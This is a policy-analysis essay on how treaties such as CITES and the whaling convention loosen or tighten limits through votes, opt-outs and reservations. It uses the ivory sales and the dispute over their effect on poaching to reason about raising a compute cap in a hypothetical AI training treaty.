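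### How a species moves between the appendices

CITES bans commercial trade in species listed in Appendix I and allows it with permits for those in Appendix II. Article XV of the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (Centre for International Law, 1973) sets the same procedure for moving a species between the appendices in either direction. A party must send its proposal to the secretariat at least 150 days before the conference. The change needs the support of two-thirds of the parties that vote yes or no, so abstentions do not count. It enters into force 90 days after the meeting for every party that has not entered a reservation by then.

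The change takes effect for all parties that don't enter reservations, no matter how many do, as under WHO's health regulations. Changes to the main text of CITES, however, need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

A party with a reservation counts as a non-party for trade in that species. Article XXIII also lets a state enter a reservation when it joins the treaty. A reservation against a ban frees the party that makes it, but its trading partners remain bound unless they have made one too. A government with ivory to sell therefore still needs a buyer outside the ban. A country that opposes lifting a ban gains little from a reservation, because other countries can still trade with each other.

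### The ban of 1989 and the Harare votes

At the October 1989 conference in Lausanne, a proposal to put all African elephants in Appendix I without qualification won a majority but not two-thirds, according to *Ivory*, a British official's report from the meeting. A compromise from Somalia then passed by 76 votes to 11, with four abstentions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Conference Calls for a Halt in Ivory Trade*. Zimbabwe had wanted different rules for different elephant populations and lost heavily. Zimbabwe and four other countries immediately announced that they would enter reservations. The ban took effect on 18 January 1990, according to *A Total Ivory Ban Must Be Installed Again*, a 2019 article by the campaign group Elephanatics.

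At the parties' meeting in Harare in June 1997, Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe asked to have their elephants moved to Appendix II so that they could sell stockpiled ivory to Japan. South Africa offered a compromise to reassure other African countries, which feared more poaching. In a secret ballot, 75 countries voted for the compromise and 41 against, with seven abstentions, the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported. It needed 78 votes, so it failed. Officials recounted the ballot five times before announcing the result, an American environmentalist told the Los Angeles Times (1997).

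Over the next day and a half, the three countries negotiated further safeguards with a working group, and the proposal won the necessary two-thirds in a second ballot. The European Union's governments, which had voted against the first version, now abstained, according to *Testimony of Donald Barry* (Barry, 1997), an American official's account to Congress. Abstaining helped the proposal because abstentions didn't count toward the total used to calculate two-thirds. The 75 votes in favor in the first ballot would have been enough if four of the 41 opponents had abstained.

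Any party with ten seconders could force a secret ballot, so a government could help loosen the limits without publicly taking a position. The United States voted against both versions and announced its votes. Barry complained that frequent secret ballots did not make governments accountable for their decisions.

### Nine conditions for the first sale

An ordinary move to Appendix II would have allowed commercial ivory exports with permits. The parties instead attached an annotation, a note to the listing that restricts what a country may trade. The listing took effect on 18 September 1997, according to IWMC's *Elephants overview*, from a group that favours wildlife trade. The three countries could then export hunting trophies and live elephants for non-commercial purposes, but they had to wait another 18 months to sell ivory. Barry lists nine conditions for the sale:

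- Governments had to correct the weaknesses in ivory controls that a panel of experts had found.
- The three sellers had to withdraw their reservations to the 1989 ban.
- Governments had to renew their commitment to cooperate on law enforcement in the region.
- The sellers needed a way to reinvest the revenue in elephant conservation.
- They had to follow the other precautions in their original proposals.
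- The parties had to agree on an international system for monitoring poaching and illegal trade.
- The Standing Committee, a smaller group of governments that acts between conferences, had to develop a mechanism for automatically returning the populations to Appendix I if sellers broke the conditions or illegal hunting or trade escalated.
- The secretariat had to verify that all the conditions had been met.
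- The Standing Committee had to agree.

The compromise allowed the three countries to export up to 59 tons of ivory, according to the Mail & Guardian. TRAFFIC's *China approved for controlled ivory imports from Africa* reports that Japan bought almost 50 tonnes in 1999 for $5 million.

The automatic return to Appendix I had a practical weakness, because the committee needed data on poaching before the sale to detect an escalation, and none existed. CITES set up a programme called Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), but its main data collection began only in mid-2002, three years after the ivory had gone to Japan.

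### The sale of 2008

South Africa's elephants moved to Appendix II in 2000. Two years later the parties agreed conditionally to a second sale of up to 60 tonnes, with 30 from South Africa, 20 from Botswana and 10 from Namibia. In 2007 they expanded the sale by consensus to include Zimbabwe and other government stocks registered by 31 January that year. They also agreed to accept no further proposals for ivory sales from these four countries for nine years after the sale.

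The CITES secretariat's *Report on the One-Off Ivory Sale in Southern African Countries* (2009) lists the conditions. Only registered government ivory from the selling country qualified, which excluded seized tusks and tusks of unknown origin. Buying countries needed laws and controls to prevent re-export and track the ivory on their domestic markets. Each destination could receive only one sale, and the sellers had to spend the proceeds on elephant conservation and on communities in or near elephant areas. The secretariat checked the stocks and the buyers. The quantities added in 2007 could leave Africa only after the Standing Committee agreed that the conditions were met.

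The committee also decided who could buy. It approved Japan in 2006 but repeatedly declined to approve China. In 2005 a technical team had judged China's system for registering ivory effective, but the committee considered the country unsuitable because so much illegal ivory went there. In 2007 its members split six to six, so China was refused. They approved China in July 2008, after the secretariat visited again and reported no irregularities. The conditions caused a long delay, with six years between the original vote and the auctions.

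| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1999 | 2008 |
| Sellers | Botswana, Namibia, Zimbabwe | Botswana, Namibia, South Africa, Zimbabwe |
| Buyers | Japan | China and Japan |
| Ivory sold | Almost 50 tonnes | About 105 tonnes |
| Proceeds | $5 million | About $15.5 million |
| Who verified the conditions | Secretariat | Secretariat |
| Who could refuse approval | Standing Committee | Standing Committee |

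The secretariat's figures for the second sale add up to 105.4 tonnes, including 4.8 tonnes that South Africa sold privately to one of the registered buyers. Stiles's *CITES–approved ivory sales and elephant poaching* gives 101.8 tonnes. South Africa sold about 51 tonnes in all, Botswana 43 and Zimbabwe less than four.

When the ivory arrived in early 2009, customs officers held it in warehouses until the secretariat had inspected the 135 crates in China and 64 in Japan. Inspectors compared about 50 tusks and pieces with the export documents and found no discrepancies. They had less evidence of how the sellers used the proceeds, since they relied on the sellers' reports. Zimbabwe reported buying 14 vehicles, mostly for anti-poaching patrols, and paying $81,082 to rural districts. South Africa had not yet approved its rules for allocating the funds.

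These checks could establish where the ivory came from and where it went, but not how the sale would affect the illegal market.

### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

Supporters expected legal ivory to take customers away from smugglers, which would lower the price of poached ivory and leave less reason to kill elephants. Opponents thought a legal trade would make buying ivory more respectable and help smugglers disguise their goods. Both effects could happen at once, and economists can't tell from theory alone which would be larger.

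Hsiang and Sekar (2016) tried to settle the question in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* using MIKE's records. Field workers at the programme's sites in Africa and Asia count elephant carcasses and judge whether poachers killed the animals. Hsiang and Sekar used the share of carcasses that were poached, known as PIKE. A raw count of poached elephants rises when there are more elephants or when field workers search harder. The share avoids this problem if field workers are as likely to find a poached elephant as one that died another way.

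The study uses 562 annual observations from 77 sites in 38 countries between 2003 and 2013. Hsiang and Sekar compared each site with its own average and looked for a sudden change in 2008. They reasoned that poachers could hardly have predicted the decision on China, because the Standing Committee had rejected the country the year before. If nothing else relevant changed abruptly in 2008, a jump in that year would be the effect of the sale.

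They found that the average illegal share rose from 0.34 before 2008 to 0.50 from that year on. After allowing for trends, they estimated a sudden increase of 0.13, to 0.47. To convert this into killings, they used the average number of elephants per site that had died naturally or been killed legally, which was 13.6 in 2007 and 13.1 in 2008. An illegal share of 0.34 in 2007 therefore implies about 7.0 poached elephants per site, and a share of 0.47 in 2008 implies 11.6, or 66% more.

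The data cannot show when in 2008 the increase began, because CITES publishes only annual figures and did not give Hsiang and Sekar the monthly ones. The committee approved China in July, so the 2008 figures include elephants poached in the six months before that. The result also weakens somewhat, to a jump of about 0.10, if the analysis includes the incomplete 2002 data.

In CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), MIKE's technical advisers rejected the study. By their analysis, poaching rose steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009, with no jump in 2008. They objected that the study ignored how many carcasses each site had reported, so a site with two carcasses counted as much as one with hundreds. They also named other possible causes of the rise, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and the nine-year pause.

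Do, Levchenko and Ma separately reanalysed the data in a World Bank blog post, *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* Seven large sites accounted for just over half of the poached elephants in the data, while 24 sites averaged fewer than three carcasses. The jump appeared only at the smaller sites, where a single judgement can change the result. If a ranger at a site with three carcasses decides that two elephants rather than one were killed illegally, the share killed illegally doubles from a third to two-thirds. When the economists randomly reclassified seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses from 2008, the jump was no longer statistically significant. They also found no marked change in ivory prices that year.

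Hsiang and Sekar answered the advisers in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, which Kenya submitted to the 2016 CITES conference. They pointed out that shipping costs were unusually high in 2008 and fell later, and that the parties had agreed on the pause in 2007. Chinese sales of gold and jewellery did not jump in 2008, and neither did poaching of rhinos, tigers and leopards, although the data on those animals were poorer. Sekar also wrote in a comment on the blog post that coding errors had produced its result. Do and his colleagues published another response.

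In their 2019 revision, Hsiang and Sekar gave more weight to sites with more carcasses and again found a jump of 0.13. This answers the complaint that tiny sites drove the result, but it may not satisfy the advisers, who wanted to account for the number of carcasses in each year. The revision gave each site one fixed weight based on its average over the whole period. Hsiang and Sekar also explain why prices cannot settle the dispute. If a legal sale makes smuggling cheaper, poaching can increase while prices stay flat or fall.

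The two sides agree that poaching was worse in the years after the sale. Neither analysis shows the lasting decline supporters had hoped for, and Hsiang and Sekar attribute the dip in 2009 largely to a drought at two Kenyan sites, where many natural deaths lowered the share of deaths from illegal killing. Their evidence for a sudden jump is substantial, but their evidence that the sale caused it is weaker, because the sale could have affected poaching everywhere at once, leaving no separate group of elephants for comparison. They claim only that the sale triggered the increase, not that it was the sole cause.

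The argument has since widened to ivory bans in general. In *Response*, Biggs, Smith and colleagues accuse Sekar and others of treating the evidence for bans as unequivocal and overlooking marginalised voices in countries with elephants.

### Neither side can win two-thirds

In 2016, opponents of the trade tried to return all African elephants to Appendix I. Botswana, which has more elephants than any other African country, supported the proposal, but it failed, according to The Ecologist's *Proposal for a ban on international trade in elephant ivory is defeated*. The four southern populations stayed in Appendix II. In 2019, the parties voted 101 to 23 against a request by Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to sell more ivory, according to Mongabay's *Bid to allow sale of ivory stockpiles rejected at wildlife trade summit* (2019).

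Namibia tried again at the conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025. It wanted to sell 46 tonnes of registered ivory and had the support of Japan, China, Botswana and Tanzania, the Mail & Guardian reported. Supporters argued that Namibia's elephant population had grown from about 7,500 in 1995 to more than 25,600 in 2023, Smit reports in *CITES votes no to Namibia’s ivory, rhino horn trade proposal*. IFAW, an animal welfare group that opposed the proposal, reported that it received 21.36% of the vote. The final session reopened only two listing decisions, both about plants, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, so the rejection stood.

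The sellers therefore remain in Appendix II but cannot sell more ivory. Their permission to sell covered a fixed quantity and ended with the 2008 sale, without another vote. The listing has no end date, and more than a third of the voting parties can block its reversal. Reversing it would not bring back the ivory already sold, which may circulate for decades. According to a report that Hsiang and Sekar quote, Chinese dealers sometimes kept the identity cards that came with legal carvings and used them to sell smuggled carvings.

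### A conditional increase in the training cap

Under the CITES procedure, the vote in the example treaty would raise the training cap to 10^25 FLOP on 1 April 2030. In a closer vote, abstentions could decide the result. A proposal would fail by 36 votes to 24, but if six of the opponents abstained, it would pass with exactly two-thirds of the 54 votes cast.

The parties could also loosen the training limit only in part, as CITES did with the ivory sales. They might let two named countries each train one model with up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, once the secretariat had inspected the data centres and a committee had approved the runs. That permission would end when the runs finished. A general increase to 10^25 FLOP would last until 40 of the 60 parties voted to reverse it, so 21 parties could keep it in place.

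If the treaty also allowed the parties to withdraw permission after signs of harm, the drafters would need to specify what evidence counts and start collecting it before the first large training run. CITES had no baseline in 1999. By 2008 it had five years of data, but experts still disagreed about what they showed. A rule that stops further runs only when harm is proven would let them continue during such a dispute. If each run needed separate approval, supporters would have to persuade the committee while the evidence was still uncertain.

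## Does an opt-out protect a state that opposes lifting a limit?

An opt-out lets a state carry on as before when a limit is tightened. It gives much less protection to a state that opposes loosening a limit, because other states can use the new permission anyway.

### Three premises and their exceptions

The argument that opt-outs protect opponents of tightening but not opponents of loosening has three premises:

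1. When a vote tightens a limit, a party that opts out keeps the freedom it had under the old limit.
2. When a vote loosens a limit, a party that opts out can only go on restraining itself.
3. The harm it fears comes from what other countries do, and crosses borders.

A party that rejects a tighter limit may keep less freedom in practice than in law. Countries that entered reservations to the 1989 ivory ban still needed buyers in countries not bound by it, and a ship whose government rejects a MARPOL amendment may still have to meet the new rule in foreign ports. But the government does not have to change its own law, and the other parties cannot accuse it of breaking the new limit.

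A state that opposes loosening a limit gains little by opting out, because governments rarely need permission to be stricter than a treaty requires. After ICAO raised the age limit for airline captains, for example, a country could ground its own older captains but not foreign ones. Under a rule like MARPOL's, enough objections stop a change for every state, but the 15 opponents of the higher training cap would be too few.

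A state that opposes lifting a limit needs only a domestic law to protect itself from harms that are mostly local. If it worried mainly about the electricity and water that data centres use, it could avoid most of the strain by keeping large training runs off its territory, whatever its neighbours allowed. But the catastrophe that MIRI fears would reach people everywhere. Someone who rejects that forecast might still worry about AI models that help criminals attack computers in other countries, and a domestic training limit would not keep those attacks out.

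For many risks, an objector's self-restraint helps in proportion to its share of the dangerous activity. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 60 parties have AI developers, that each of the 20 would host one run above the old cap every year, and that each run had a 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 18%. If five of those 20 opposed lifting the cap and held back, the chance would fall to about 14%. If none of the opponents had developers, their restraint would not reduce it.

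### How objections worked for whaling

Governments have objected to many changes under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946. The convention's schedule contains the catch limits, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC), on which every party sits, can amend it. An amendment needs three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, according to the IWC's *Press Release* (2011). It takes effect for every government that has not objected within the time allowed, normally 90 days. The amendment does not bind a government that objects until that government withdraws its objection.

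Governments used this right long before the general ban on commercial whaling. In 1954 the IWC forbade the killing of blue whales in the North Atlantic for five years. According to a letter reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, Iceland delivered its objection by hand two days before the deadline, and the next day Japan objected to a ban in the same paragraph.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero. The 25 votes in favor were one more than the three-quarters majority required of the 32 votes cast. The ban, usually called the moratorium, is in paragraph 10(e) of the IWC's *The Schedule*. It applied from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and from 1986 near the coast. The paragraph also required the IWC to assess the ban's effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits. But it has no end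 date, so the limits stay at zero until three-quarters of the votes cast are in favor of changing them.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, and the paragraph entered into force for the other members on 3 February 1983, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection that July. Japan withdrew its objection in stages that took effect between May 1987 and April 1988. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* attributes Japan's decision to worldwide pressure, so a legal right to opt out did not protect a government from pressure to stop using it.

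Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It has killed more than 17,000 minke whales since the moratorium took effect, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. A government that wants to keep its old freedom has to object to every rule that would take it away. Norway therefore also relied on a second objection, lodged in 1985, because the whales it hunted had been classified as a protected stock, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1998*.

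Iceland did not object in 1982 and left the convention ten years later. In June 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). The IWC refused the reservation by 19 votes to none, with three abstentions and 16 governments not taking part, according to the depositary's *Status of International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*. Iceland submitted the same reservation in May 2002 and became a member that October. The reservation lets it continue commercial whaling, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*.

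Mexico responded in February 2003 with a statement, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, that it would not regard Iceland as a party to the convention in relation to itself. Mexico could refuse to have treaty relations with Iceland, but this did not prevent Icelandic ships from hunting whales.

### When the vote would have ended the ban

At a 2018 meeting in Brazil, Japan asked the IWC to allow commercial whaling again. The proposal lost by 27 votes to 41, according to *IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling*, an account by the Earth Island Institute, a campaign group. It needed 51 of the 68 votes cast.

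If Japan had won the 2018 vote, a government that opposed whaling could have objected, but this would have kept the limit of zero in force only for its own whalers. If it had none, the objection would have had no effect on whaling, and Japanese ships could still have hunted whales that cross many countries' waters. The opponents prevented this by outvoting Japan's supporters, and their right to object played no part. The three-quarters rule mattered more in 2006, when *Another Close Call* reports that members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary", a majority far too small to end the moratorium.

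At its 2014 meeting in Slovenia, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a catch quota for Greenland by the necessary majority, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, an American campaign group. A notice in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* shows that the Czech Republic objected to the amendments adopted at that meeting, which included the quota. Whatever its reasons, the Czech Republic is landlocked and gave up no whaling by objecting, and its objection could not stop Greenlanders from using their quota.

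A high voting threshold also offers limited protection, because a government that cannot win the vote to lift a limit can leave the treaty. Japan now hunts whales commercially as a non-member of the International Whaling Commission (IWC). Japan, Norway and Iceland together killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). That total includes whales killed under objections, under Iceland's reservation, under scientific research permits and outside the IWC, so it overstates what the opt-outs alone allowed.

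### To whom does a state owe a limit?

The default rules of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* might let a state that opposes a looser limit hold other parties to the old one, which the argument so far has assumed it cannot do. Under Articles 30(4) and 40(4), the old text still governs relations between a party that accepted an amendment and one that did not, so the party that refused might argue that the others still owe it the old limit. The strength of this claim depends on whether each party owes the duty to every other party separately or to the group as a whole.

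Many treaty duties are between two countries. For example, France owes Japan a duty to protect the Japanese embassy in Paris. If two countries agreed on different rules for each other's embassies, no other country would lose anything.

For duties of this kind, a state that opposes loosening a limit can protect itself by refusing the amendment, because it can still hold other states to the old rule, not only itself. Suppose a treaty requires exporters of a toxic chemical to give the importing country 30 days' notice, and the parties vote to reduce this to five. An importer that has not accepted the change can still demand 30 days from every exporter, while other importers get five.

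A government cannot apply a cap on AI training towards some parties and not others in this way. If it permits a laboratory to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the old cap, because 45 parties have accepted the change, it no longer keeps to the old cap towards the other 15.

Fitzmaurice (1958), in *Report on the Law of Treaties*, addressed these differences as special rapporteur of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted what became the Vienna Convention. Pauwelyn (2003), in *A Typology of Multilateral Treaty Obligations*, sets out the three kinds of treaty that Fitzmaurice distinguished:

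- Under a reciprocal treaty, such as the one on diplomatic relations, the parties exchange benefits in pairs.
- Under an interdependent treaty, such as a disarmament treaty, each party performs because the others do.
- Under an integral treaty, such as the Genocide Convention, each party must perform whatever the others do.

Pauwelyn calls reciprocal duties bilateral. He classes both interdependent and integral duties as collective, because a state owes them to all the parties at once in pursuit of a common interest.

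Fitzmaurice wanted any later agreement among only some of the parties to an interdependent or integral treaty to be void if it conflicted with that treaty. Governments adopted a weaker rule in Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, which prohibits such agreements but leaves them valid. The International Law Commission's 1966 commentary on its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* gives a disarmament treaty as an example of a treaty whose main rules a few parties may not change among themselves.

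A training cap would probably count as an interdependent duty. A government that fears falling behind in AI accepts a cap because its rivals do, much as a state gives up weapons because others give up theirs. This classification would not be automatic, because Pauwelyn presumes that treaty duties are bilateral and examines them one by one. In an AI treaty, the cap could be a collective duty, while a duty to answer another party's questions about a data centre would be bilateral.

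Lawyers can also disagree about the same treaty. Pauwelyn argues that the duties of World Trade Organization members are bilateral, since trade takes place between pairs of countries. Carmody (2006) replies that they are collective, because they protect shared expectations about how governments will behave. Governments in a dispute over an AI treaty could make either argument if the text didn't specify whether its duties were bilateral or collective.

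### What the 15 opponents could claim

Suppose the example treaty requires 45 parties to ratify a higher cap before it takes effect, and has no rule about parties that refuse. All 45 supporters ratify, and the 15 opponents do not. A laboratory in one of the 45 countries then begins a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The opponents could argue that because they have not accepted the amendment, the original treaty, which forbids the run, still governs their relations with the country that hosts the laboratory. They could add that the duty to respect the cap is collective, so the host country cannot perform it for some parties and abandon it for others. The run would therefore breach the treaty, even though 45 governments have agreed among themselves to allow it.

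If this argument is right and one of sixty parties refuses a higher cap, the other fifty-nine would still owe that party compliance with the old cap, even if they all ratified the new one. Each party would have something close to a veto over every increase, although the treaty requires only three-quarters of them to accept it. A tighter cap does not raise this problem, because the parties that accept it can follow it without breaking the old cap, and a party that refuses it remains bound only by the old one.

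The supporters could answer that all 60 parties had a chance to take part in the amendment, unlike a private deal among a few. The International Law Commission insisted on this distinction, and accepted that an amendment meant for everyone may end up applying only between some parties. The supporters could also argue that a threshold of 45 would achieve little if one holdout could stop the other parties from using the permission. The opponents could reply that the threshold decides when the amendment enters into force, but not what the parties that accept it still owe the rest.

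Supporters of lifting the limit would gain little by showing that the countries with the most at stake had agreed. Pauwelyn favours a reading of collective duties under which the parties most affected by a breach can give up their own rights but cannot release a state from its duties to the other members of the group.

The drafting history does not settle the point. In 1964 the International Law Commission proposed that states that help to draw up an amendment but do not join it should lose the right to object when the others bring it into force. It dropped the rule two years later because it thought an absolute rule might go too far. It expected such objections to be very unusual, but it left room for them. The opponents' reading follows quite directly from Article 40(4), but it would turn a three-quarters rule into something near unanimity, and a tribunal might doubt that the drafters intended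 this.

Even if the opponents were right, they might not be able to stop the training run. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which Pauwelyn discusses, a breach of an interdependent duty can injure every other party, even those that suffer no measurable damage. A country with no AI laboratories could therefore demand that the run end. But it would need a court or treaty body with the power to hear its claim, and the majority that voted for the higher cap might control the treaty's own bodies.

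The Vienna Convention also lets a party suspend an interdependent treaty towards all other parties after a serious enough breach. This remedy is useful to a state that wants to resume building weapons because its rival has cheated. But the 15 opponents want less AI training, so freeing themselves from the cap would defeat their purpose.

### How the treaty could settle the question

The default rules apply only where a treaty does not set its own. Drafters can decide what the parties owe those that refuse a change, and some existing clauses affect those obligations. The table applies five rules to the 15 opponents, assuming the cap is a collective duty and enough parties accept the increase.

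| Rule in the treaty | Could the 15 claim that the old cap still binds the other 45? |
|---|---|
| A change binds every party (Montreal Protocol) | No, because the higher cap applies to the 15 as well |
| An objector counts as a non-party for trade in the species concerned (CITES) | Probably not, because a non-party cannot normally enforce the rule |
| A change takes effect for every party that has not objected (whaling) | Doubtful, because the 45 are under the new limit, but the clause does not mention what they owe to objectors |
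| An objector counts as a non-party only for the amendment (MARPOL) | Possibly, because the 15 are still parties to the old rule |
| No rule on the point (Vienna Convention default) | Yes, with a serious argument that could still fail |

The treaty could remove most of the doubt with one sentence providing that a higher cap, once in force, applies in relations among all parties, including those that have objected. The 15 would then know from the start that opting out gave them no claim against larger training runs abroad. If the drafters wanted every party to have a veto over increases, they could explicitly require unanimity, so that governments would not first learn of the veto in a dispute after a laboratory had begun training.

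Under Article 17 of the 2009 convention on high-seas fishing in the South Pacific, a member has 60 days to object to a decision, such as a catch limit for jack mackerel. It can object only on the ground that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or the wider law of the sea. It must explain its reasons in detail and adopt alternative measures with an equivalent effect. A review panel then examines the objection. In 2013 a panel agreed with Russia that the members' division of that year's jack mackerel catch unjustifiably discriminated against it.

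These conditions mainly restrain a member that wants to fish more than a new limit allows. Norway could reject the whaling moratorium without giving a reason or setting another limit, but a member of the South Pacific body cannot reject a limit that way. A member that opposes a higher catch limit could also use the procedure, by arguing that the increase conflicts with the convention's duty to conserve fish stocks. But the panel mainly decides what the objecting member itself must do, so a finding in that member's favour might not lower the limit for the others.

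Drafters of an AI treaty could give a panel wider powers over increases in a cap. If any of the 15 opponents objected, the panel would examine whether a cap of 10^25 FLOP was compatible with the treaty's purpose, and the old cap would stay in force for all 60 parties until the panel reported. The opponents would gain an independent hearing and some delay, but they would need to persuade the panel with evidence about training runs that no laboratory had yet carried out lawfully.

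## Why would a state agree in advance to be bound by votes it may lose?

The 15 opponents of the higher cap could have stayed out of any treaty that allowed others to outvote them. A government that accepts binding votes gives up its veto before it knows what the other parties will propose, and in return the other parties give up theirs.

### What a veto costs

Guzman (2012) argues in *Against Consent* that international law relies too heavily on consent. If every affected state must agree to a change, only changes that leave no state worse off, which economists call Pareto improvements, can pass. A single loser can block a change even when the winners would gain more than the losers would lose. In Guzman's example, a country's factories pollute its neighbour. Stricter controls would benefit the two countries taken together, but the polluter refuses them because it would pay the full cost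 and enjoy only part of the benefit.

States that gain from a rule can sometimes get the losers to agree by offering them something in return. In the 1990s, developing countries accepted stronger patent and copyright rules in a package that gave them access to foreign markets, though Guzman notes that they may also have feared exclusion from the trading system. Such bargains get harder as more states take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement. By 2012, the World Trade Organization had 153 members and had spent more than a decade on a round of talks without result.

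A voting clause can replace these side payments if states expect to win more often than they lose. Suppose three states face three proposals. Under each proposal, two states would gain 5 and the third would lose 3, with a different loser each time. All three proposals would fail if they needed unanimous consent. Under majority voting they all pass, and each state gains 5 twice and loses 3 once, for a net gain of 7.

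Wins on some votes can make up for losses on others only if the same states don't always lose. That is more likely in the European Union, whose members vote on many subjects. Guzman treats the EU as the main exception to the rule that states must consent to their obligations. In a treaty with a single number to vote on, the same governments could lose every time. A state that opposed raising the training cap to 10^25 FLOP would probably also oppose raising it to 10^26. If it feared a catastrophe, small gains from other votes would not make up for losing the vote that led to it.

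Guzman's main complaint is that requiring consent favours the status quo. He accepts that it blocks harmful changes as well as useful ones, but thinks international law leans too far towards blocking change. When a treaty already contains a cap, though, the same bias protects the cap from being raised. A government that wanted a low cap could agree with Guzman about votes to tighten it and still insist on unanimity for votes to loosen it.

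### Is joining the treaty consent to the vote?

Legally, a state that ratifies a voting clause has accepted the procedure and must respect the result. Scholars disagree about whether it has consented to that result in any fuller sense. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) quotes Oona Hathaway's explanation of the argument that it has, which she does not necessarily endorse. On this argument, a state cannot foresee every decision, but it has knowingly joined a process that will change its obligations over time.

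Helfer rejects this argument. He calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds a member state that has not ratified or otherwise affirmatively accepted it, even if the state agreed to the procedure for adopting it. Most treaties, he says, do not commit their members so openly to evolving duties. And a government that dislikes a new rule may ignore it, whatever it signed earlier, because no world police force can make it obey. He also quotes Christian Tomuschat, who calls advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction" because accepting a procedure is different from accepting everything it produces.

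Guzman doesn't defend binding votes as a form of consent either. He describes the UN Security Council's binding decisions as nonconsensual, although every UN member accepted the Charter that authorises them. He wants more nonconsensual rules, but he doubts that governments will agree to broad powers to make binding ones. In practice, he proposes that international organisations issue stronger recommendations and that states feel more pressure to follow them.

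He also criticises the idea that states have consented to customary law "once removed", by accepting the way custom develops. Most states never had a say in those rules and cannot withdraw from them. A voting clause in a treaty is easier to defend because each government explicitly ratified it and can usually leave. Helfer replies that withdrawal is often very difficult in practice and does not excuse breaches committed before it takes effect.

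Ratification also gives parliaments a chance to examine a new obligation. Under a binding vote, a parliament examines the clause that allows such votes once, and may never examine the limits later set under it. Helfer thinks worries about democracy are more pressing for rules adopted this way, though he leaves them aside to concentrate on the rules' advantages and drawbacks. How much a parliament has approved depends on how much the clause allows. If the clause lets the parties double a training cap once, members can debate the doubled cap before they ratify, but they cannot know what they are accepting if it lets the parties choose any number.

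Jutta Brunnée, as cited by Helfer, argues for faster procedures because ordinary treaty-making is too slow for environmental problems that change quickly. In her account, majority adoption and tacit acceptance have turned conferences of the parties into something like legislatures for single issues. But she finds only a handful of treaties that allow comparable changes without an opt-out, and those treaties require the decision to be made by consensus.

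*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examines competition law, climate change and terrorist financing. It finds that international law remains largely consensual, but that governments increasingly bypass it through informal or unilateral arrangements. Consent matters less in these arrangements, and a few states often dominate them. The article is mainly descriptive, as Benvenisti and Downs note in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, but its findings are a reason for smaller states to accept votes. If the countries with the largest AI developers could settle a new cap among themselves, a veto inside the treaty would give the other parties little influence. They would have more in a vote among 60 parties, even one they might lose.

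### Do states obey rules they voted against?

Binding votes bring more states under a rule, but they also bind states that have more reason to break it. Helfer presents this as a trade-off between participation and compliance. An outvoted state can try to renegotiate, find an exemption or leave, but he thinks it is most likely to disobey.

How likely a state is to agree depends on the problem. In preventing terrorist attacks, every state's protection can depend on the country that does least, so each has a reason to do its part if the others do theirs. With pollution, each country gains from the others' cuts but would still save money by avoiding its own. A treaty can counter this temptation by reserving some benefits for members that comply. When Mauritania failed to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other parties removed its status as a developing country, so it lost important benefits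 under the treaty.

A training cap could resemble either case. A government that believes larger training runs endanger everyone should be willing to respect a tighter cap as long as its rivals do, while one that mainly wants a lead in AI has a reason to cheat. States that lose a vote to loosen the cap have less bargaining power than states that lose a vote to tighten it. Loosening gives them no new duty to break, so the majority has less need to win them over.

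### Why the default matters

Governments' choices also depend on how a treaty frames their options. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, studied reservations and other mechanisms that let states vary how far they commit themselves. She argues that the framing "matters powerfully", in ways that behavioural economics explains better than rational choice theory. If governments only compared costs and benefits, it should make little difference whether they had to send a notice to accept a commitment or to refuse it.

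One of her examples is the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. Only a small percentage of parties accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes about a treaty when the treaty let them opt in, according to Climate Home News' *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*. States can also opt in more generally, by declaring that they accept the court's jurisdiction over their legal disputes with other states that have done the same. Only a minority of UN members had made this declaration when Guzman wrote in 2012, and the United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

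Opt-out procedures have produced much higher rates of acceptance. Of the 196 parties to the International Health Regulations, 11, or under 6%, rejected the 2024 amendments, and three governments opted out of the Basel Convention's new rules on plastic waste. But these amendments concerned health and waste, while Galbraith's example concerned the jurisdiction of a court, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the default. Drafters may also choose an opt-in because they expect many refusals. And silence is weak evidence of approval, since a state may stay silent only to avoid a quarrel, as Guzman points out in discussing customary law.

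The record of the International Court of Justice suggests that few governments would accept majority voting if the AI treaty required them to opt in to it. More would probably accept it if it applied to every party that did not opt out on joining. But the states that opted out might well be the ones with the largest AI developers, and then a high number of acceptances would achieve little.

### Limits on what a vote can do

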